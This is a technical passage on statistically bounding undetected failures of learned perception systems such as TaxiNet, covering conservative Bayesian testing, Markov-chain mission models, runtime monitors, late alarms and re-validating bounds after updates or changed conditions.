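Engineers can check this by ranking the anomaly scores of the few real failures they have among those of the simulated ones. If the predictor scores both kinds alike, the real scores should be spread evenly through the ranking. A cluster at the low end means the predictor misses real failures more often than simulated ones. The real failures have to come from a random audit or another source that does not depend on the predictor, because failures found through its alarms all have high scores.

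Ten real failures can reveal only a large difference between the predictor's miss rates on real and simulated failures. Suppose the alarm threshold is set so that the predictor misses 5% of simulated failures. If it misses real failures at the same rate, it will miss three or more out of ten only about 1% of the time, so three misses are a clear warning that the rates differ. But if the true miss rate for real failures is 20%, three or more misses will occur in only 32% of such tests, so the engineers would usually have no clear reason to doubt their simulator.

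Even if the predictor detects all ten, its real miss rate could be as high as 26%. Thousands of simulated failures cannot lower that figure unless engineers assume the simulation is faithful.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

A confidence bound does not give the probability that a particular system is safe. Berk and colleagues illustrate this with a company that tests many sensors. Suppose only 1 in 5 meets the safety target, half of those pass the test, and 5% of the unsafe ones pass by luck. Then almost 30% of the approved sensors are unsafe. Calculating that figure requires knowing what share of the sensors met the target before the test.

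Bayesian methods include such prior knowledge, but they normally need a complete prior distribution, and when a test finds no failures the result depends heavily on the prior's shape. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) lets the assessor make one main statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test.

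For a clean test, that worst prior has only two possible failure rates. It puts the assessor's confidence θ on ε itself, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out, because such a system is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean demands, the confidence that the failure rate is at most p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

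Take the aircraft's limit of 5 undetected failures per 100,000 runs as p, and let ε be a tenth of that. The number of clean runs needed for 95% confidence depends on θ:

| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 114,000 |
| 50% | 65,000 |
| 70% | 47,000 |
| 90% | 17,000 |
| Not used (3/n rule) | 60,000 |

Zhao and colleagues reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

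The reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior statement, so that statement needs evidence. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no test. Zhao and colleagues have in mind cars with simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For a learned predictor, the evidence might be that earlier predictors built in the same way met the goal. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes. Engineers would have needed about 600,000 clean runs per predictor to show by testing alone that each of those earlier predictors met the goal of 5 undetected failures per million runs.

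The method has two further limits. First, even a long clean record cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor has said nothing about how likely such rates are. Second, a single failure sharply increases the number of runs needed. Suppose the assessor with 90% confidence adds only that the rate cannot be below 1 in a billion, and the test then contains one undetected failure. The number of runs needed rises from 17,000 to about 231,000, compared with 95,000 under the classical method. This is because the worst prior now puts the 90% on a rate of 1 in a billion, at which even one failure would be very unlikely, so the failure counts heavily against the assessor's belief.

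The worst prior also depends on which measure of reliability is being assessed, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior chosen for one measure can give optimistic results for another. Salako (2025) therefore derives separate worst cases for the probability that software will run without failure in the future, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests whose outcomes may depend on each other.

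In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) objects that these calculations treat all miles alike and can therefore be optimistic even when they are called conservative. In an invented example, cars drive 500 miles without an accident. The assessor had expected the most dangerous of five conditions to make up only 10% of driving, but it makes up 127 of the 500 miles, or about 25%. Popov's model updates both the accident rate in each condition and the expected mix of conditions. Its published distributions imply that the estimated average accident rate rises from about 2.3 to 2.45 per 1,000 miles, even though no accidents occurred.

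That increase is reasonable only if the test miles represent how the cars will be used. If engineers deliberately sent the cars into difficult conditions, the mix of conditions in the test is not evidence of normal use. Keeping the original mix and updating only the accident rates gives about 1.95 per 1,000 miles, which is an improvement. The safer practice is to record results by condition and estimate the mix from normal operation.

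### When the target is out of reach

Results by condition are also useful when the overall bound is too high, because they may show where the system is already good enough. Suppose the aircraft has completed the following tests without an undetected failure, and the limit is still 5 per 100,000 runs:

| Weather | Share of runs in service | Clean test runs | Upper 97.5% bound per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
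| Dry | 80% | 80,000 | 4.6 |
| Wet | 20% | 2,000 | 184 |

The average of the two bounds, weighted by their share of runs, is about 41 per 100,000, eight times the limit. The engineers should report that figure with its 95% confidence and state that the system has not met the target for general use. But the dry-weather result supports letting the aircraft steer itself only on dry taxiways, with a pilot steering in the wet. The bound for automatic runs would then be 4.6 per 100,000, which is within the limit.

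A restriction works only if it is enforced, preferably without relying on the suspect camera. If 1 permitted run in 1,000 is wet despite the restriction, the bound rises to 4.8 but still meets the limit, because the 2,000 wet test runs show that most wet runs are safe. The tests did not include snow, so every run in snow counts as an undetected failure, and even 1 such run in 100,000 takes the bound over the limit.

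The report should also separate what the engineers observed from what they assumed. It should give the number of real and simulated failures, the evidence connecting the two, the source of any weights, and how much the result depends on a prior. If the bound uses 90% prior confidence, the report should also give the bound calculated without it.

To lift the restriction at the same level of confidence, the engineers would need about 56,000 clean wet runs. They could collect some of the data while a pilot steers and the vision system only records its estimates and alarms. But a pilot keeps the aircraft near the centre line, so the camera will rarely record the views it would have if the system's own errors had steered the aircraft several metres off. Those positions need separate tests with the system in control, on a closed taxiway with a pilot ready to brake.

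## From one demand to a whole mission

The bounds so far apply to one demand, such as an image or a run along the taxiway. A mission contains many demands, and its risk depends partly on whether perception failures and missed alarms are isolated or persist from one image to the next.

### Adding over demands

If undetected failures occur on at most a share p of images, the probability of at least one such failure in T images is at most T × p. This bound adds the probabilities for each image, as the earlier bound did for the three causes of harm, so it holds however the images are related.

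A five-minute run at 10 frames per second contains 3,000 frames. To stay within the budget of 5 undetected failures per 100,000 runs, engineers who add up the probabilities for each frame need a joint probability of at most 1 in 60 million per frame. If undetected failures last 30 frames on average, the sum counts each one 30 times, so the true probability per run is about a thirtieth of the bound. Counting whole runs instead of frames avoids this overcounting.

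As with the assumptions of a safety proof, assuming independence would hardly tighten the sum's bound when the total is small, but it matters over longer periods. An aircraft that makes 20 runs a day and meets the target of 1 harmful run in 10,000 can expect 0.73 harmful runs a year, so the sum limits the probability of at least one to 73%. That probability would be 52% if the runs were independent, and lower still if the harmful runs all fell on a few foggy days. The sum also gives the expected number of harmful runs, which is 0.73 in every case and is what the operator of a large fleet wants to know.

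Sinha and colleagues calibrate the predictor only on the first failure in a run, because the fallback ends the run there. They therefore don't need to add up the probability of a missed failure over the frames in a run.

### When misses persist

Multiplication comes in when harm requires several misses in a row. Suppose a perception failure lasts ten frames, any alarm during that time would be early enough, and the predictor misses 10% of failed frames. The probability that it raises no alarm at all depends on how one miss affects the next:

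| Relation between misses | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 in 10 billion |
| After a miss, the next frame is a miss half the time | 1 in 5,000 |
| After a miss, the next frame is a miss 90% of the time | 1 in 26 |
| The scene decides, so all ten frames have the same outcome | 1 in 10 |

All four rows agree with a measured miss rate of 10% per frame. Without further evidence, the only valid bound is the last one.

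Even if we measure how often one miss follows another, we can greatly underestimate the chance of a long run of misses. Suppose the predictor never recognises 5% of failures, such as those caused by fresh tar, and misses each frame of the others independently with probability 5.3%. The average miss rate is again 10%, and a miss follows a miss 53% of the time. Extrapolating from that 53% gives a 0.03% chance of ten misses in a row. The true chance is 5%, almost entirely because of the failures the predictor never recognises.

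The remedy is the same as for clustered test frames. Engineers count each failure as one event, however many frames it lasts, so 600 frames from 60 failures count as 60 events.

### TaxiNet as a Markov chain

A run also has a feedback effect that neither adding nor multiplying describes, because each reading changes where the aircraft goes next. Păsăreanu and colleagues represent this with a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. They build it in five steps:

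1. **Divide the taxiway.** The aircraft's position falls into one of five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and its heading into one of three bands of about 23 degrees. Together they make 15 states. Leaving the taxiway or turning too far leads to an error state that ends the run.
2. **Replace the camera and network with a table.** Of 7,035 test images with a straight heading, the network read 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right. In the model, a straight heading therefore produces these readings with probabilities of 67.5%, 30.4% and 2.1%.
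3. **Add the controller and the aircraft.** Both follow fixed rules. If the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, but the reading says it is heading left, the controller steers right. The aircraft moves one band to the right and now heads right.
4. **Add the guard.** An image passes with probability 0.821. Otherwise the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. For images that pass, the model uses a second table, in which the network reads a straight heading correctly 72.7% of the time.
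5. **Calculate.** PRISM, a program for analysing such models, computes the probability of reaching an error state within a set number of steps.

Because the table replaces the whole network, the calculation is fast. PRISM takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, which contain 29 moves. The paper plots the results as curves, with lower error probabilities when the guard is on. For an aircraft that starts on the centre line and heads straight, the printed transition probabilities give roughly these chances of exceeding either limit:

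| | After 3 moves | After 29 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Without guard | 2.6% | 47% |
| With guard | 1.2% | 27% |

The guard roughly halves the risk per move, but the aircraft would still fail in more than a quarter of runs. These figures should not be read as predictions for a real aircraft, because the model is so coarse that a single wrong reading can shift the aircraft by a whole band. The model is more useful for showing how the risk grows. Without the guard, the risk is zero on the first move, 1% on the second, and about 2.3% per move once the aircraft has had time to wander. Extrapolating from the average over the first three moves would give a 25% chance of failure over 29 moves, about half the model's own figure.

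But the paper's confidence intervals stop after those first moves. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed them with the tool FACT, which derives a formula for the mission's risk in terms of all the unknown transition probabilities, then finds the lowest and highest values the formula can take within the statistical error of the counts. The formula grows so quickly that the calculation could not get past four steps within two hours.

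Even to get that far, they had to leave out transitions that never occurred in the test data. For example, the network read none of the 2,101 left headings as right, so the model with intervals gives that mistake zero probability. By the 3/n rule, it could still happen in up to 0.14% of cases. They did include the unseen transitions in one smaller calculation, and the interval hardly changed.

### Ten pictures of the same scene

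Like the earlier calculations from the TaxiNet images, the model assumes independent images and fixed conditions. For simplicity, it also treats position and heading errors as separate. The guard adds two more assumptions.

The first is that the same share of images passes in every state. In the published counts, the guard rejects 5% of images when the aircraft heads left, 21% when it heads straight and 19% when it heads right. The paper mentions that a separate rate for each state would be more precise, and the data for it already exist.

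The second assumption, that repeated readings are unrelated, has a much larger effect. Under this assumption, the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179 to the power of ten, or about 1 in 30 million, which adds up to about 1 in a million over 30 steps. But the aircraft barely moves between consecutive pictures, so if glare caused the first rejection, the second picture probably contains the same glare. If the scene alone determines whether a picture is rejected, the chance of an abort at a given step is the chance of a first rejection, 17.9%. If each step also brought a new scene, 99.7% of the 30-step runs would end in an abort.

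An abort is safe if the fallback works, so persistent rejections mainly cause delay. When rejections are independent from one attempt to the next, retrying is dangerous because each attempt gives a wrong reading another chance to get through. Suppose the network misreads every picture of a stretch of worn paint, and small changes between pictures determine whether the guard detects the error. The guard misses about two-thirds of misread headings, so with up to ten attempts, the chance that a wrong reading gets through is 99.998%. Even if the guard missed only 5% of errors, the chance would be 40%.

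*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect for systems in which a planner keeps proposing actions until a checker accepts one. If the checker wrongly accepts a share α of bad proposals and its mistakes are independent, it accepts at least one of k bad proposals with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. If nothing is assumed about how the mistakes are related, that probability is at most k × α. If the checker makes the same decision every time, retrying adds no risk.

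Engineers should therefore measure the aircraft's guard and its retries as one unit. A demand begins with the first picture and ends with an accepted reading or an abort. Recordings of ten successive pictures at many places on the taxiway would give the abort rate and the share of wrong readings that the guard accepts.

### Where steering errors lead

The network's accuracy depends on where the aircraft is, and a steering error takes the aircraft to places where the network is worse. The TaxiNet test images show this for position:

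| True position | Test images | Read correctly | Read as centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% | 38% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% | 63% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% | 84% |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% | 34% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% | 24% |

Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the good result at the centre to training data that came mainly from aircraft following the line. Confusing "left" with "far left" is harmless because the controller steers the same way for both. Reading "far left" as "centre" is dangerous because the aircraft is then in the last band before the edge and the controller does not steer it back.

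Only 398 images support the model at the far left, where a mistake is most serious. If they cluster in sequences of about 19, as the earlier TaxiNet study found for heading errors, they amount to about 21 independent observations. An overall error rate hides this weakness because these images make up less than 4% of the test set.

A per-frame bound therefore applies to a mission only if the test frames have the same mix of positions as the mission. Engineers can get that mix by letting the system steer during the test. Otherwise they need a separate bound for each true state, like Scarbro and Mangal's, and enough images from positions a well-steered aircraft never visits.

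### Bright and dark taxiways

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) relax the assumption of fixed conditions in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They split the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that the network's heading estimate was correct for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They then built a separate Markov chain for each lighting condition. Unlike the earlier model, theirs counts position and heading errors together.

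A scenario in their method is a stretch of 20 steps in one kind of light. For each scenario they compute a summary with two parts. The vector b gives the probability of an error from each starting state, and the matrix A gives the probabilities of the states in which the aircraft can finish. To join two scenarios, they calculate

b₁ + A₁b₂,

which is the risk in the first scenario plus the risk in the second from wherever the first one leaves the aircraft. The summary therefore carries the effect of earlier steering errors forward. The table gives the worst case for an aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight, with a probability of at least 90%:

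| Light in the two scenarios | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Redrawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The order matters because an aircraft that has just crossed a dark stretch is more likely to be off the line when it enters a bright one. The last row pools all the images, as the original model did. Its result happens to be close to the average over bright and dark runs, but it would mislead an operator deciding whether to allow night operation, because the risk in the dark is 18 times as high as in bright light.

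Often nobody knows the order of the scenarios in advance. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position with two properties. If the condition holds at the start of any scenario, the probability of an error in that scenario is at most ε. And if no error occurs, the condition holds again at the end. The probability of an error in k scenarios, in any order, is then at most

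1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The proof works because ε limits the risk in each scenario given that the earlier ones ended safely. It does not assume that the scenarios are independent, although this formula looks like the one for independent events.

For bright and dark taxiways, the proof of the rule uses ε = 0.306. The bound is 31% for one scenario, 52% for two and 97% for ten. (The 52% is below the 55.1% in the table because the condition rules out some of the starting positions allowed there.) With bright light only, the proof works with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 10% for ten scenarios.

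The bound holds for every order of scenarios, but it is loose because the rule applies the worst rate to each one. Watson and colleagues also tried the rule on a simulated race car that steers by laser scanner. For tracks made of right turns and straights, ε is 0.13, so the bound for four segments is 43%. The exact worst case for four right turns from a good starting position is 6.9%. They advise taking the absolute figures "with a grain of salt" because the models are very simplified. Comparing the figures is still useful to a designer. Adding left turns to the track raises ε to 0.74, which suggests improving the car's performance on left turns first.

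Splitting by light removes only the dependence that light causes. Within the dark scenario, the model still draws each reading independently, so a dark taxiway with worn paint looks no worse over 20 steps than one with new paint. Analysts have to identify each persistent condition that affects the network and give it its own scenario.

### A risk for every step, or one for the whole run

Wan and colleagues give a mission bound that does not need a Markov model of the aircraft. Their system keeps a region that should contain the true state, and it permits only actions that are safe from every point in the region. If no such action exists, it starts the fallback. For the taxiing aircraft, the region might be "between 1 and 3 metres left of the line". The bound is

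P(safety violation) ≤ sum of the risks at each step + η,

where η is the probability that the safety proof behind the permitted actions and the fallback does not hold. The risk at a step is the probability that the region leaves out the true state, plus any error in checking the action.

Each risk must hold whatever happened earlier in the mission. An average over ordinary runs is not enough, because the planner might steer the aircraft to a place where the region is wrong more often. This condition is demanding for a learned vision system, but it keeps the bound valid whichever planner proposes the actions.

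Engineers can instead bound the probability Γ that the region is wrong at any point during the run. If the check on actions is an exact calculation, the bound becomes Γ + η. Suppose a run has 3,000 frames and the region is wrong on 1 frame in a million, with the errors coming in episodes of 30 frames. Adding the per-frame risks gives 3 in 1,000 per run, but the region is wrong at some point in only about 1 run in 10,000. A test that counts whole runs can show this lower rate.

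Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that no amount of calibration can overcome. Take two situations that call for different decisions, such as an aircraft on the centre line and one that is following a strip of tar towards the edge. Let δ be the total variation distance between the sensor data they produce. For any rule that decides from those data,

P(dangerous action permitted) + P(safe action refused) ≥ 1 − δ.

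If the two situations look identical, δ is zero. A system that wrongly permits the action in only 5% of the dangerous cases must then refuse it in at least 95% of the safe ones. The camera-only monitor on Kim and colleagues' robot arm, which could not tell a full bottle from an empty one, came close to this limit. Watching for longer helps only if the later images differ between the two situations. Avoiding this trade-off requires a sensor that can tell the situations apart, an action that is safe in both, or a proof that the dangerous one cannot arise.

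### Cautious Markov models for monitors

A monitor can also use a Markov model during the run. From the sequence of readings, it infers which true states could have produced them and calculates the probability of a safety violation within the next few steps. Because it uses the sequence, the monitor can take persistence into account. Five odd readings in a row may mean that the aircraft has followed the wrong line, even though a single one may mean little.

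Such a monitor depends on accurate transition probabilities. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) therefore learn an interval for each probability from simulated runs. Suppose an aircraft in the outermost band left the taxiway on the next move in 5 of 50 recorded cases. The estimate is 10%, but a 95% interval runs from about 3% to 22%. The monitor calculates the risk using the values within the intervals that produce the highest result.

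This monitor provably never reports a lower risk than the best possible monitor with the same sensors, provided the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. The calculation time grows only polynomially with the length of the sequence. Calculating a worst case this way may also avoid the obstacle that limited the TaxiNet intervals to four steps, because it does not require one formula for the whole mission.

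The proof does not cover errors in the model's structure. Engineers must list the states and possible transitions, and if "the network has locked on to a strip of tar" is not among the states, no interval will account for that failure. Even the best possible monitor can be wrong, because it works from the same ambiguous readings.

*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) assumes the model is known and checks whether a given monitor can miss an alarm. A missed alarm is a sequence of readings after which the risk under the model is above a chosen threshold but the monitor raises no alarm. There are finitely many sequences up to a given length, so an algorithm can establish that none of them is a missed alarm. In one example, with sequences of up to three readings and a threshold of one in four, the risk stays below the threshold after every sequence that raises no alarm.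 The proof applies to the model, so the miss rate in service still depends on how well the model fits the aircraft.

### Alarms that come late

Persistent failures leave more time to raise an alarm, but the fallback may need that time too. Engineers should therefore record how long each alarm takes, and not only whether it comes. Suppose the delays after the start of a perception failure are as follows:

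| Delay of the alarm | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 s | 80% |
| 0.5 to 1 s | 12% |
| 1 to 2 s | 5% |
| No alarm | 3% |

The miss rate is 3% if the aircraft can wait 2 seconds, but 20% if it can wait only half a second. The same predictor may therefore be adequate at walking pace but useless at taxiing speed.

Delays can be long in practice. *RESCUE* (2026) tests monitors for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into actions. For each episode, it finds the last checkpoint at which an intervention could still have rescued the task. In one test condition, every real monitor raised its alarm after that checkpoint in more than half of the episodes that had both an alarm and such a checkpoint. Late alarms count as misses in a safety argument, though the paper cautions that they are not always the monitor's fault, since the chance of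 rescue often disappears early in these episodes.

The usual detection metrics can hide the problem. All 262 failures in the *RESCUE* data were tasks that ran out of time after 220 steps, so a score that rises with episode length looks like a good detector. One simple score, the number of steps since the robot last made progress, had an AUROC of 0.979, which fell to 0.637 after correction for episode length.

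The time available also depends on how much margin the vehicle has when the failure begins. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) sorts a vehicle's situation into levels called safer, safe, unsafe and bad. The monitor can assess the risk incorrectly for two cycles from "safer", or one cycle from "safe", before the vehicle breaks its safe-distance rule. From "unsafe", every assessment has to be correct. A monitor that checks too seldom may miss the step from "safer" to "safe" and so start the fallback too late.

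Extra margin therefore buys extra chances to raise the alarm, but they are worth little if misses persist from one cycle to the next.

A mission bound can account for all these quantities. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, credits such a bound to Kaczmarek's *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops* (*Neurocomputing*, 2026). According to Al-Eryani, Kaczmarek treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor with measured miss and false alarm rates and a measured distribution of delays, and bounds the probability of failure over a finite period. Al-Eryani calls this the strongest existing guarantee for an imperfect monitor.

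A simple bound with the same ingredients, though not Kaczmarek's own formula, follows from the budget for one run:

P(harm) ≤ P(perception failure) × (share never detected + share detected too late) + P(any alarm) × P(fallback fails).

As before, a further term covers the other assumptions of the safety proof. Suppose perception fails in 1 run in 100, and the predictor never detects 0.3% of these failures and detects another 0.4% too late. This causes 7 harmful runs per 100,000. A false alarm on 1 frame in 100,000 can affect 3% of runs if each run has 3,000 frames. Including true alarms, at most 4% of runs then depend on the fallback. If the fallback fails after 1 alarm in 1,000, it adds 4 harmful runs per 100,000. The total is then 11, which is above the target of 10. Without the late alarms, it would be 7.

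Because misses can persist, the miss rate in this bound has to be a rate per failure, measured over whole episodes.

Al-Eryani's own objection is that such rates exist only if errors arise at random. The paper studies mobile networks, where an attacker may control some of the measurements. If the attacker controls enough of them, a safe and an unsafe course of events can produce identical data, and the monitor's past miss rate can't be used to predict how often this will happen. Taxiway cameras are rarely attacked, but the objection still applies to them because someone could paint a misleading line on the ground.

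## Keeping the bound valid when the system or its surroundings change

A bound on undetected failures applies to one perception network, one predictor and one mix of operating conditions. Retraining the network, adjusting the alarm threshold or sending the machine to a new place can make the bound wrong, even while every component still appears to work.

### An unchanged monitor with a changing driver

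The miss rate depends on both components, so it can change even if the predictor does not, as in the hypothetical TaxiNet update in the first section. Terrosi and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

One experiment used a neural network trained to drive a car and saved at five stages of training. A separate safety monitor, which did not change, used lidar and no machine learning. It estimated how fast the car was approaching an object from two successive scans, and it braked if the remaining distance became too short.

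The test had 2,400 scenarios, made from 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each of the five networks drove all of them without the monitor. The team then replayed the recorded actions with the monitor on, to test it on the same crashes. In a fresh run, a false alarm might have slowed the car and kept it from reaching the hazard.

The monitor's coverage is the share of these crashes that it prevented, or one minus its miss rate. The table compares the second and fifth stages, which were the two safest networks on their own. Rates are per 1,000 kilometres:

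| Traffic | Training stage | Crashes without monitor | Coverage | Crashes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 2 | 500 | 76% | 120 |
| Lightest | 5 | 290 | 57% | 125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 2 | 690 | 75% | 173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 5 | 510 | 60% | 204 |

With twice as many vehicles, the later network crashed 26% less often on its own but 18% more often with the monitor.

In the lightest traffic, training mainly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and the number that the monitor could not prevent hardly changed. In the heavier traffic, that number rose by about 31 per 1,000 kilometres with the later network.

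An engineer who reused the second stage's coverage for the fifth would have predicted 107 crashes per 1,000 kilometres, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual figure was 174, so the prediction was 39% too low. The update would have appeared to cut crashes by 31%, but they rose by 13%.

Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Each traffic level had 600 runs per network, with at most one crash per run, so the standard error of the 18% rise is at least 12 percentage points. Taken by itself, that rise could be due to chance. The average rise of 13% has a standard error of at least 6 percentage points. The drop in coverage is much too large to be due to chance.

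The simulated car was very immature and crashed every one to three kilometres. The monitor watched the whole driving system, not just its perception, and in the tests it could prevent crashes but never cause one. All five networks came from a single training run. The researchers present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as evidence of how common it is in real cars.

The monitor's false-alarm rate also rose at the two levels with extra vehicles, from 0.4% in the first stage to 0.8% in the fifth. In a budget like the one for the taxiing aircraft, that would increase the risk from failed fallbacks.

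They leave open whether training the network on the monitor's alarms would reduce coverage further. There is good reason to expect that it would, because the alarms, though an easy source of difficult examples, contain only failures that the monitor already detects.

### Which old results survive an update

After a change to either component, engineers should run both together and count the undetected failures again. How much of the old evidence they can reuse depends on the change.

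Lowering the alarm threshold keeps the old bound valid if every alarm starts a fallback that ends the run. The predictor still raises all its earlier alarms and some new ones, so undetected failures can only become rarer. False alarms become more common, so engineers have to recalculate the risk from the fallback. This reasoning fails for TaxiNet's system, which takes another picture after an alarm and may accept a wrong reading from it. If engineers raise the threshold, they always have to count undetected failures again.

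**Replacing the predictor** does not change the perception network's failures, so engineers can test the new predictor on stored recordings of those failures, provided it was not trained on them. But if the old predictor's alarms ended the recorded runs, the recordings don't show what would have happened next had the new predictor stayed silent. This gap does not arise when a supervisor ended the runs at the first perception failure, as in Sinha and colleagues' calibration.

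**A new perception network** has new failures. Engineers can reuse the recorded images and true positions by running the new network on them and counting its failures. But the images show only places the old network steered to, so some runs with the new network in control are still necessary.

If the two networks are nearly identical, engineers can also limit the damage without labelling anything new. Suppose the error tolerance is 1 metre, and they already have a bound on how often the old network was off by more than 0.8 metres while the predictor was silent. The new network can be off by more than 1 metre only if the old one is off by more than 0.8 metres or the two readings differ by more than 0.2 metres. On the same images, therefore,

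The probability that the new system fails without raising an alarm is at most the sum of three probabilities: that the old system's error exceeds 0.8 m without an alarm, that the two systems' readings differ by more than 0.2 m, and that the old system raises an alarm when the new one does not.

Engineers can measure the last two terms by running both versions side by side, without a record of the true position. The final term is zero if the predictor has not changed and uses only the image. The method suits small changes, such as compressing a network to run on a cheaper chip. Retraining usually changes so many readings that the bound becomes useless.

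Each update adds another chance of a wrong bound, just as testing another candidate predictor does. To keep the chance of any wrong bound over 20 updates at 5%, engineers can allow each bound a 0.25% chance of being wrong. A test of n runs with no undetected failures then gives a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n, so meeting the aircraft's limit of 5 undetected failures per 100,000 runs takes 120,000 such runs per update instead of 60,000. If engineers test every version on the same recordings, they must not use failures found in them to improve the next version.

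### New weather, new places

If the mix of conditions changes but each condition still looks as it did in the test, engineers can reweight the separate bounds, as they did for dry and wet taxiways. If the images within a condition have changed, the old bound no longer applies, and the changed-conditions term in Sinha and colleagues' theorem helps only if someone can quantify it.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, turn this calculation into a running record. Their method divides the operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keeps separate counts of successes and failures for each. It also updates its estimate of how often each situation occurs. They tried it on a network that detects people in driving photographs:

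| Situation | People in the images | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

CUBICS, which starts each situation with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, estimates a 25% detection rate for fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues class this fog among the situations where detection looks adequate but the data are thin. But 22 people are enough to show a weakness. With 95% confidence, the network detects at most 42% of people in such fog, although some of the 22 may come from the same photograph.

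The overall detection rate would hardly show the problem. If fog at dawn or dusk rose from 0.1% to 5% of encounters, the rate would fall only from 65% to 63%.

A few misclassified records can also hide it. If 1% of the clear daytime records were classified as fog, the fog category would contain 42 misclassified records and 22 real ones, and its estimate would rise from 25% to about 51%. Rare situations are the most vulnerable to this error and are often the dangerous ones.

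CUBICS also gives old and new observations equal weight. Suppose a system has handled 10,000 demands without an undetected failure, and then a scratched lens raises the rate to 1 in 100. The next 500 demands produce about 5 undetected failures. The failure rate over the full record is then 5 in 10,500, about a twentieth of the current rate. Counting only the latest 500 demands would reveal the change, but even 500 demands without an undetected failure cannot support a bound below 0.6%, so no choice of window gives both a quick reaction and a very low bound.

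Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot account for situations that nobody has defined. Their experiment also had no failure predictor and counted every missed person. The counts used in a safety argument should include only undetected failures, and in normal operation they come from random audits of silent frames.

Nor does any such record bound the risk from a deliberate attack, the case that Al-Eryani raises.

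### Tests that run for as long as the system does

After release, engineers want to check the data every week and react as soon as the claim looks wrong. An ordinary 5% test, repeated every week, will eventually raise a false alarm. Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often engineers check the data.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test as a series of bets against a model of the system. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it on each observation, on terms that cannot make money on average if the model is right. It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. If the model is right, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20.

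Suppose engineers claim that at most 1 run in 1,000 contains an undetected failure, and they audit runs chosen at random. After each undetected failure they multiply the wealth by 10, and after each clean run by 0.991. At the claimed rate, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1.

If the true rate rises to 1 in 100 at the start of the audit, the test raises an alarm after a few hundred audited runs on average. But if the rate only doubles, to 2 in 1,000, the chance that it ever raises an alarm is at most about 20%. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the claim still holds.

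This bet reacts slowly after a long clean record. After 1,000 clean runs, its wealth is about 0.0001, and it takes six undetected failures in quick succession to reach 20. Restarting the test would solve this, but each restart adds a new 5% chance of a false alarm. Kurečka and colleagues instead average over many betting rules, so the rules that fit the data come to dominate the average.

Small failure rates take much longer to check. For the aircraft's limit of 5 per 100,000 runs, a similar bet would need 4,000 to 8,000 audited runs on average to detect a tenfold rise. At 20 runs a day, one aircraft would take seven months to a year to complete them, and two to four undetected failures would typically have occurred by then.

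However many observations a monitor makes, it can miss a change if it tracks only the overall success rate. In one of the paper's examples, a robot moves left or right along a line, and the model expects 65% to 85% of its moves to succeed. A wind that the model leaves out raises the success rate to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. If the robot moves equally often in both directions, 75% of its moves succeed overall, which is within the expected range. A monitor has to take the direction into account to detect the wind. Similarly, an aircraft's vision system could get better on dry taxiways and worse on wet ones while its overall failure rate stayed the same.

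Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply sequential testing to a safety certificate. The certificate is a learned measure of danger that, if valid, does not rise on average from one step to the next. The monitor's wealth grows when the measure keeps rising. They point out that an alarm means the data no longer support the certificate, but does not predict that the machine is about to become unsafe.

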